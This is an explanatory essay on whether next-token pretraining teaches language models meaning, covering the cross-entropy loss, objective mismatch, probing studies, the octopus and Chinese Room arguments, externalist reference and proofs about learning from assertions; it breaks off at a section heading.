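# Does Next-Token Pretraining Learn Meaning, and Where Does Its Objective Fail Users on Hard Tasks?

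## What the models are trained to do, and what meaning could be

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, assign probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it becomes good at one narrow task, predicting a missing or upcoming piece of text. Although this task is defined without reference to meaning, the resulting programs answer questions, translate and write working code. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a program could do all that without having learned what the words mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

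Part of the trouble is that "meaning" covers several different things, and "predicts text well" is less clear than it looks.

### Predicting tokens

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current systems get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab, so it is replaced with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which is replaced with e to give ede. On a large body of English text, the same procedure produces single tokens for common words and fragments for rare ones. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber,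 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens.

In next-token prediction, the model receives the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, "Yesterday, the weather" very probably continues with "was", but after "Yesterday, the weather was", both "nice" and "bad" are plausible, and even a very good model can't tell which comes next. Kong and colleagues also imagine friends who meet in a bar, talk, and order "a …". A model that used only the last few words might assign a high probability to a three-course menu, while one that also used the earlier mention of the bar would assign more to a beer or a cocktail. The same objective therefore covers grammar, habit and keeping track of a scene. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, a next-token predictor can also generate text by repeatedly drawing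 a token and appending it.

Masked-token prediction hides some tokens in a text and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known model trained this way. In "The ___ barked at the postman", the strongest clue is "barked", which a next-token model would not yet have seen when predicting the missing word. Almost all of today's chatbots are trained with next-token prediction.

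### The loss, and what an average can hide

Both objectives use the same score, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, next-token training minimises

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Masked training takes the same average over the hidden positions only, with all the visible text as the condition. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A correct token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. Blind guessing among 50,000 tokens costs 10.8 nats a time. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model faces at each token.

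The lowest reachable loss on ordinary text is above zero because writers are not fully predictable. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces the true probabilities, giving "nice" after "the weather was" exactly as often as writers do.

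A model can have a low average loss and still fail to predict the fact a reader most needs. In the 1,000-token minutes of a meeting, for example, a single yes-or-no token might record whether the board approved the budget. If further training raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss at that token falls by ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59 nats. Averaged over the document, the improvement is about 0.0006 nats per token. Another model could improve its average by the same amount while its answer about the budget stayed at chance. It would only have to raise the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by 0.06 per cent of its value, such as from 0.5000 to 0.5003.

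Training does not necessarily ignore such tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. If one token in a thousand resembled the budget vote, there would be 15 billion of them, and a model that learned a general way to predict them correctly would benefit on each one. The budget vote example shows only how little we can learn from the average.

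Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found this dilution in models of that period. They used LongEval, a test that buries a number in a long document and asks for it. Most of a correct answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, and only the last few tokens give the number. Across documents of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number tracked the models' accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to it. In a collection of government reports, fewer than a tenth of the tokens depended strongly on distant text. Perplexity on such tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on long-document tasks (negative because lower perplexity is better), and giving them extra weight in training raised LongEval accuracy by up to 22 per cent. Averaging over all tokens therefore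 explains much of perplexity's failure to track performance on long documents.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the worry for the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. The theorem covers a wide class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model copies ever longer stretches of some string with complete certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them shrinks towards zero. This happens because the model's outputs for two nearly identical strings become nearly identical as the input grows. The researchers compared a run of 0s with the same run ending in a 1, using both a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the run lengthened, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two strings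 drew closer together, though with a good deal of noise in Gemma's case. The training signal from the miscopied string also fades, so more training on it would not help much. The theorem guarantees that such strings exist but does not establish how often anything like them appears in ordinary documents.

Similarly, a model comparing two sentences can prefer the right one partly for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) measured how much of the difference in perplexity between paired sentences came from the pivotal word or two that differed. On one set of pairs, those words sometimes accounted for all of the difference. On a set about stereotypes, they accounted for at most half, and full stops accounted for some of the rest in every model tested.

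### Five things "meaning" can be

A person who understands the sentences "Anna put the key in the red box. Then she carried the box up to the attic" has done several things, and could in principle have done some without the others.

One account of meaning is reference, which connects words to things. The link between words and the objects, perceptions or actions they concern is called grounding. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students for the meaning of "red". They are stumped, although they have picked out red things easily since childhood, because they learned the word through experience rather than a definition. But reference cannot be the whole of meaning. In Gottlob Frege's classic example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in what Frege called their sense.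 A model that has only processed text has never encountered anything red, and sceptics emphasise this point most. Their best-known argument is the octopus argument, about an eavesdropper with access only to messages.

A second candidate is truth conditions, or how the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. In formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that treats meaning with logic, "a big gray elephant" becomes "there is some x such that x is big, x is gray and x is an elephant". The formula is true if at least one object meets all three conditions. Kennington objects that the formula doesn't explain how a machine would tell that anything is gray, which is the grounding problem again.

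One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "Anna put the key in the red box" entails "Anna put something in a box". Inference also includes probable conclusions, such as that the box was light enough to carry. People often draw conclusions in what they write, so learning these relations from text is more promising than learning reference from it. Some theorists think such relations make up much of meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill for this "conceptual role" view, on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. The view suits terms like "justice", "prime number" and "quark" well, since nobody learned them by having one pointed out.

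Meaning could also include the speaker's intention. Somebody who tells you about Anna and the key may be helping you find it or complaining about Anna. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain linguistic meaning in terms of what speakers intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that, on this approach, one could not even settle which words a speaker had produced without the right intentions behind the utterance. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) draws a sceptical conclusion from similar ideas. It argues that the conventions that give English words their meanings are arbitrary, and that a speaker's communicative intentions determine which conventions govern a particular use. Without such intentions, a program's output would have no meaning. Even if that is right, it concerns the program as a speaker. Whether the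 program can work out what its user intends is a different question, and much easier to test.

The last sense of meaning is the state of the situation a text describes. After the second sentence the key is in the attic, though neither sentence says so explicitly. A reader who keeps track of such changes will predict later sentences better than one who does not. Experimenters like this sense because they can build small worlds in which they know the right answer at every step.

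A program could track the key perfectly without any connection to an actual key. A camera that labels faces with names has something like reference but draws no inferences. So a result about one sense of meaning does not apply to the others without further argument.

### Why text might carry meaning at all

The case for learning meaning from text starts from the 1950s distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so comparing contexts is a way to estimate how close two words are in meaning. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, stated that difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

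In Harris's example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same sentences, except those about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares fewer of their sentences. A computer can compare words this way by counting how often other words occur near each one. In a textbook example that Kennington reproduces, "apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" occur near "data" and "function". Each word's counts form a list of numbers, and similar words have similar lists.

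Neither Harris nor Firth claimed that form, the observable strings of a language, determines meaning by itself. Harris wrote that the structures of form and meaning are similar in various respects but not identical. Firth treated the words that habitually occur with a word as one level of its meaning among several. Another level was the "context of situation", which includes the people present, what they do and the objects around them. A model given only text never receives most of that context. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues that the two linguists' theories differed in substance, though textbooks tend to cite them together.

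### Requirement, acquisition and use

"Does predicting text teach meaning?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether perfect prediction would require meaning is a question about text more than about any machine. The answer depends on whether entailment, for example, shapes what people write so strongly that no predictor could match the text's probabilities without having the entailments. The question has an answer even if no perfect predictor exists, and proof is a sensible way to look for the answer.

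Actual training stops short of perfect prediction, so it may not acquire every aspect of meaning that perfect prediction would require. Data are limited, several rules may fit them equally well, and the budget vote shows how much can depend on the last 0.0006 nats of loss. We could therefore learn little about a very good but imperfect model from a true theorem about perfect predictors. A real model might also learn some aspect of meaning that perfect prediction does not strictly require, because doing so was the easiest way to reduce the loss.

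Whether a model uses what it learned in pretraining when a user asks for something depends partly on the kind of model. A base model has had only pretraining. Given a question, it continues the text as similar documents tend to continue, so it might produce an answer or, as on an exam paper, more questions. Post-training is all the training that developers do afterwards. It consists of further training on good answers and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Baptista and colleagues note that the training on good answers can use the same loss as pretraining, on a smaller and better-chosen set of texts. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained.

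Objective mismatch is a difference between what a model was trained to do and what its user wants. Suppose most people who write about some historical event get the date wrong. The lowest-loss prediction then favours the wrong date, so a base model that gives it is doing what it was trained to do, even though the user wanted the right date. The model need not have misunderstood anything, and may even have stored the correct date from better sources, but someone who sees only the answer can't tell this mistake from ignorance. Post-training changes the objective and can narrow the gap, but a reward only approximates what people prefer.

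To find out whether a model lacks a piece of information or has it but doesn't use it, researchers examine the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes at each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property, such as the location of Anna's key, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, researchers need further experiments to check whether the model itself relies on what the probe found.

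Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used probes to study a case in which a model represents a user's intention but often fails to act on it. Each message shared something the sender had made, such as a birdhouse, and an opening clause showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. The closing words were the same either way. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, a probe distinguished the two intentions with an accuracy of 1.00 on phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 0.48, no better than chance. Yet when senders wanted appreciation, the model's ordinary reply respected that only 65 per cent of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. When Kwon adjusted the hidden states along a direction related to the one the probe used, the figure rose to 98 per cent. Probes reached 0.99 in the base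 versions of two models, so pretraining had already supplied the information.

Three of the six models showed the gap clearly, and the other three respected the sender's wish between 82 and 93 per cent of the time without help. All six had 14 billion parameters or fewer. These messages stated the sender's wish fairly plainly. When the model had to infer it from a detail, such as the birdhouse being a present for the sender's mother, probes still reached 0.87 to 0.95, but the word-only classifier rose to 0.65, so vocabulary alone partly predicted the wish. For the three models with the gap, an unwanted critique was poor evidence that the model had missed what the sender meant.

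## Thought experiments: can meaning be learned from text alone?

The best-known argument for answering no grew out of a blog post, a response to it and a long discussion on Twitter. People sometimes call that discussion the 2018 Semantics Megathread, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the argument its standard form (NLU is natural language understanding). It runs roughly as follows:

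1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller's first premise defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that the listener open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across all its uses, and what they know about the situation. Someone who hears "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon" has to work out that the photographer wanted the speaker to pose with a hand inside a coat. Bender and Koller also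 require conventional meanings to have interpretations, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true. Their definition therefore combines the speaker's intention with truth conditions, and it doesn't count relations between words as meaning.

The second premise limits the argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings, whatever their design and however much text they are trained on. The argument does not cover a model that also learns from photographs, or from pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailments, because such data contain more than form. It applies more directly to a base model than to a chatbot that has had post-training.

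The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Someone who finds a phrasebook with the right-hand column torn off seems unable to restore it. Bender and Koller support the premise with three stories.

### The octopus and the code that nobody runs

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B used to praise messages about ropes and nails, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!"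 A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, which the octopus can't give.

The last episode is a prediction about behaviour, which Bender and Koller tested on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. When they typed in A's plea about the bear and the sticks, GPT-2 answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice in reply. Developers have also trained these chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and often on images, so their success does not refute the argument as stated. But GPT-2's reply was poor evidence of a limit in principle.

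In the second story, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no record of what any program does. The example is useful because a program's meaning is easy to state as the function from its inputs to its outputs. After training, someone asks the model to run a program and report the result. Bender and Koller admit that this request is unfair, but they think it is unfair because the training data lack the necessary information. In their view, anything that had learned what Java means would be able to execute it.

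Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that real code is full of unit tests, short checks that programmers write to catch mistakes. The line "assert area(3, 4) == 12" records that the function "area" should return 12 when given 3 and 4, so the text does contain some inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would amount to partial grounding. This reply looks weak for next-token prediction. After "assert area(3, 4) ==", the model must assign a probability to every number that could follow, and it will predict better if it has learned what "area" computes, even if nobody has told it that the line is a test. Researchers have since studied formally how much such assertions reveal, and have trained small models on programs that steer a robot around a grid.

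In the third story, a model has a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. This case is harder to answer than the Java case because text contains many descriptions of how dogs look, but none of them ties the word "dog" to a pattern of pixels.

Bender and Koller also point out that children do not learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings support the argument less than they seem to, because television supplies pictures along with speech, so the children who watched it had more than form and still did not learn. They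 lacked someone to interact with. The studies also concern how children learn from far less language than a model receives, not what the language itself contains.

### Searle's room and the stochastic parrot

The octopus thought experiment resembles an older one, the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions from a library of rule books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, although the person inside does not.

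Searle grants that the room behaves perfectly but argues that running the right program is not enough for understanding, so no conversation, however good, could count against him. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. A system that conversed flawlessly after training only on text would therefore count against their position.

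Bender and Koller consider translation programs that learn from separate bodies of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. If these became as accurate as programs that learn from translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. This position is consistent, but if every success can show only that the task needed no understanding, their argument no longer predicts any failures and becomes a version of Searle's.

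In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the sceptical view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a stochastic parrot as a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about other problems, which Bender (2025) lists in lecture slides: the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, poorly documented training data full of dominant viewpoints "& worse", and synthetic text that can mislead people or reproduce oppression. Someone could accept all these warnings and still think models learn meaning. Gyges comes close to this position in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calling many of the ethical concerns valid but the parrot claim either irrelevant or completely wrong.

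The argument about meaning does not require that a model repeat sentences it has seen, although the word "parrot" suggests this. Even the octopus can compose new sentences in B's style, but on Bender and Koller's account it has no meaning to express with them. Whether a model's sentences are original or copied therefore doesn't settle whether the slogan is right. The word "stochastic" also adds little to the argument. Stephen Downes, in his commentary *You Are Not a Parrot*, argues that if human thinking takes place in a neural network, then it is stochastic too. He adds that the octopus and parrot arguments are circular.

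### Traces of the world in text

People usually write because something happened or because they want somebody to know something. The expressions they use, and the order they put them in, therefore depend on facts and intentions that the training data leave out. In the torn phrasebook, likewise, the missing column helped determine the remaining one.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, base their reply on this dependence. They argue that people have recorded immense knowledge in text over centuries of writing and research, and that a learner can acquire it without direct contact with the things it describes. They borrow the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as sense experience can, which is how anyone alive today knows about the Roman senate.

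*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes how a model might recover facts from text. Training text shows the same words in a huge range of contexts, so a model can find out which changes in context alter what comes next. For example, if wet matches fail to light across thousands of stories, whether their heads are red or brown, the model can learn that wetness affects the next words but colour doesn't. Scientists identify causes in much the same way, by varying one circumstance at a time. Pietsch adds that the causal structure a model finds in text represents the world's only if the texts are well chosen.

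That condition is the part of the reply most open to objection. People do not write about things in proportion to how often they occur. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs, which writers seldom describe as four-legged because nearly all dogs are. People also write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or already eaten. A good predictor can correct for some of this, because other texts contain measurements, explanations and arguments about who is right. But if two situations would lead people to write exactly the same things, a model could not learn from any amount of text which one was real.

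Bender and Koller answer more generally that people constantly form new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks learners that find rules. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, without storing a list of sums. They also reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. But the text also differs in kind, since the octopus mostly overhears two people exchanging trivial notes about their day, while a language model is trained on mechanics textbooks and advice about bears. Even so, the traces reply mainly supports the learning of inferences and situations. It could explain how a model comes to predict that a wet match will not light, but it does not show that the model could pick the match out of a drawer.

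### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, instead reject the first premise, objecting that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. On their conceptual-role view, introduced earlier, text is a rich source of information about meaning, and they conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of it. If meaning lies in the relations among a system's internal states, as they hold, researchers can't establish it or rule it out from the system's design, training data or objective without examining those relations.

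An obvious objection to the conceptual-role reply is that some of the relevant roles connect words to things outside language. A cook who could reason perfectly about saffron's price, origin and uses, but could not find the jar on the shelf, would be missing part of what other cooks mean by the word. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. Pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" links perception to language, and other links lead from language to action. The objection has little force for abstract terms, which the view suits best, so the reply may be right about much of mathematics and law but incomplete for words like "saffron".

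A word's conceptual role also doesn't determine what the word refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Before either planet has chemistry, its inhabitants draw the same inferences with the word "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Someone who holds the conceptual-role view can accept this and answer that the theory was never about reference, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about what to call meaning.

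### Reference borrowed from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the possibility of learning to refer from text alone, arguing that a speaker needs much less to refer to something than people suppose. Their argument draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

Suppose some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and your friend Luke texts you the same sentence after reading it in a mistaken article. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantive belief about him fits Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same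 way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

A language model's training text has such a history too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience does not by itself prevent the model's words from referring, and that whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. They compare the model to Izzy, a man kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is text on a screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally, most people would accept that his "Peano" meant Peano.

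The best objection comes from within externalism. Saul Kripke, one of its founders, wrote that someone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* uses this passage to argue that models cannot borrow reference because they lack intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They think the required intention must be slight, as it is in children who can't explain what reference is, and they leave open whether models have it.

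*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also argues that speakers need more specific intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Belonging to the community of English speakers does not settle it. The intention need not be conscious. It can be that her internal representation of the flying animal led her to use the word. The paper denies that models have anything similar, partly because they encode "bat" as the same list of numbers for both meanings.

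That is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, says that older systems gave "bank" one list of numbers whether the text was about rivers or money, while transformers go on to compute a new list that depends on the surrounding words. A model's hidden state at "bat" can therefore differ between a story about a cave and a report on a cricket match, which can affect what it writes next. It is still disputable whether this amounts to an intention, but it is wrong to claim that models have nothing to tell the two senses apart.

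Grindrod himself thinks it is a mistake to look for mental states in the model. Words already have meanings in a language, and a theory of linguistic meaning can explain how a newcomer comes to use them. He applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, in which "producers" know the person a name refers to and keep its use tied to that person, while others rely on the producers. According to Grindrod, language models can use a name meaningfully but cannot act as producers.

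Even if externalism succeeds, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one, just as Luke refers to Peano but would fail any examination on him. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words *bear* a relation to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether the model can *learn* that relation. The externalist result still matters somewhat to users, because it would make a chatbot's wrong answer about Peano a false statement about him rather than a meaningless string.

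### A map inside the model

Anders Søgaard and others have responded to the octopus argument by pointing to the model's internal organisation. If a model's hidden states are related to one another in the same way as things in the world, perhaps that shared structure lets them represent those things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines when such a correspondence would be enough for representation.

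A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that the relations among the states have the same pattern as the relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are each active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. According to some models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short way to its goal. A 2021 study that Williams discusses compared language models' hidden states for colour words with a standard map of how colours differ, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

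Williams objects that such matches can arise by chance. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. A correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it. What the system does must depend on the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the relations among things outside it.

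Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes 2024 experiments in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted the change in hidden state that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

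The second condition is more difficult because a model of text might succeed for the wrong reason. Text about colours has a structure similar to that of the colours themselves, so a hidden state could match the colours merely by matching the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital but has correctly predicted what people write. We have to decide what the model is supposed to do before we can tell whether a match with the real world explains its success.

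Williams thinks the answer depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining reinforces probable continuations whether or not they are true, whereas reinforcement learning from people's ratings favours answers partly because they are true or helpful, which makes truth part of the task. A base model might still use a map of the real world as an intermediate step in making its predictions. For instance, it could imitate somebody who is bad at geography by starting from the right answer and changing it.

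Researchers could test these possibilities by adjusting a model's hidden states to more closely fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that text most often mentions together, which might include Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. The adjustment that improved performance more would show which structure the model relied on. Performance here means giving high probability to the next token for a base model, and giving true answers for a model trained on ratings. Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023. When they moved the hidden states for a city away from its true coordinates, two models became much worse at naming its country. However, Williams points out that they scored purely pretrained models on whether their answers were true and never tested the rival structure based on word use.

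If content depends on history, a short round of further training could turn a map of word use into a map of Europe while leaving the map almost unchanged. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, believes that this later training mainly controls a model's output and does little to its internal representations. The probes described earlier are consistent with this, since they found senders' intentions in base models too. Williams can answer that training changes what the map is for, but anyone who thinks content depends on a system's present state rather than its history will find that hard to accept.

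### Disagreements about words and about results

Some of this dispute is about how to use the word "meaning". Bender and Koller allow that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning", in the way that syntax captures something about it. Piantadosi and Hill would call much of the same knowledge meaning. Both pairs could agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether to call what it knows meaning. Whether the externalist reply is right makes no difference to test scores either, because on that view speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

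On other points the sides should expect different results. If the form of a program contains no information about how to execute it, a model trained on code alone should predict a program's output no better than a guesser who knows which outputs are common. If text carries enough traces of what programs do, the model should be able to work out results it has never seen. Similarly, when researchers replace the vocabulary with an invented one, a model that depends on familiar wording should struggle, while one that has learned the underlying relations should cope once it has the new words' definitions.

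Suppose someone takes a model trained only on text and tells it which shades a few of its colour words stand for. If the model's internal arrangement of colour words matches the arrangement of the colours themselves, it should be able to match the remaining words to roughly the right shades. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the labels had supplied the grounding. Even so, the number of labels needed would measure how much the text had left out, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether the model learned "meaning".

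Thought experiments can show what follows from a definition. If meaning includes a link to things outside language, then text alone does not contain that link, however fluent the learner becomes. Thought experiments can also overturn a definition, as the Luke example does for the idea that people must know something true about whatever they refer to. They cannot establish how much a statistical learner would recover from trillions of words. The octopus fails when the bear attacks because Bender and Koller wrote the story that way, and readers who find the ending plausible are relying on intuitions about statistics that they have had little chance to test. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Ellie Pavlick concluded in 2023 that researchers should study the models' representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

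## Proofs about what perfect prediction of text would reveal

Bender and Koller's story about Java code raises the question of how much of the language's meaning an ideal learner could recover if programmers keep writing lines such as "assert area(3, 4) == 12". Mathematical theorems about ideal learners can help answer this because they ignore the limits of data, computing power and training, so they are a good way to find out what the text itself contains.

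### Recovering meaning from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, gave their learner more help than real code would. It can query an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text to their left and right. In a language of whole-number sums, for example, the oracle returns "yes" for "4" and "2+2". Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so a huge collection of code might give a language model something like access to this oracle. A learner that fails even with the oracle should also fail with only the code.

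The learner succeeds if it can emulate the language, which takes an encoder and a comparer. The encoder turns each expression into a representation and may query the oracle a finite number of times. The comparer, which has no access to the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. The same encoder and comparer must work for every language in some class, because the learner is not told in advance which language it will get. Emulation requires less than understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. A successful learner would identify "2+2" and "4" as interchangeable without connecting either expression to four coconuts.

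Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can legally appear. In a language of sums, "2+6" is always 8. Python is not strongly transparent, because "x" is 2 after "x = 2" and 5 after "x = 5". In the proof, the encoder goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each has the same value as the given expression. It returns the position of the first match. For both "2+6" and "4+4" the first match is "8", so they get the same position, while "4+5" gets a different one. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. Since values do not depend on context, the comparer only has to check whether two positions are the same.

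A similar procedure works for entailment if the oracle answers queries about entailment instead of equality. The encoder then has to store a table of answers that grows exponentially with the length of the expression, so the procedure is impractical.

### The hidden number

Emulation can become impossible when the same expression takes different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages based on Python. Every program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is less than M. The program then prints either leq() or True. Each program spells out its own n. M has the same value throughout a language, but no program reveals that value, which may be infinite. To emulate the language, the learner must be able to tell which values of n make leq() equal True.

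Suppose M is infinite, so that leq() is always true. The encoder tries n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000, gets "equal" each time, and eventually has to stop. But it would have received the same answers if M were 1,001. It therefore produces the same representations for both languages, and the comparer gives the same result for n = 5,000. That result is wrong for one of them, since 5,000 is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. The same failure occurs however many queries the encoder makes, because M could be one greater than the largest n it tried.

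This result is much narrower than a proof that nobody can learn meaning from form. A learner who is told M can emulate the language easily. If n has an upper limit, the learner can learn all it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries when n goes up to a million. The proof also requires that M might be infinite, because a learner who knew M was finite could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed. The difficulty doesn't come specifically from a lack of grounding either, because someone who could run the programs but not look up M would get the same yes-or-no answers, one n at a time, and would be just as uncertain after any finite number of runs.

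Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version, in which a text introduces an unspecified number and then states that some n is less than it, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They also describe a problem with text by many authors. Suppose the oracle returns "yes" whenever at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. If Ann thinks both sentences are false, the oracle returns "yes" whether Ben agrees with her or thinks the second is true, so even unlimited queries cannot reveal whether anyone believes the second sentence. A yes-or-no answer does not record how many authors agree, but ordinary text contains some of that information in how often people write things.

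### Entailment in the probabilities

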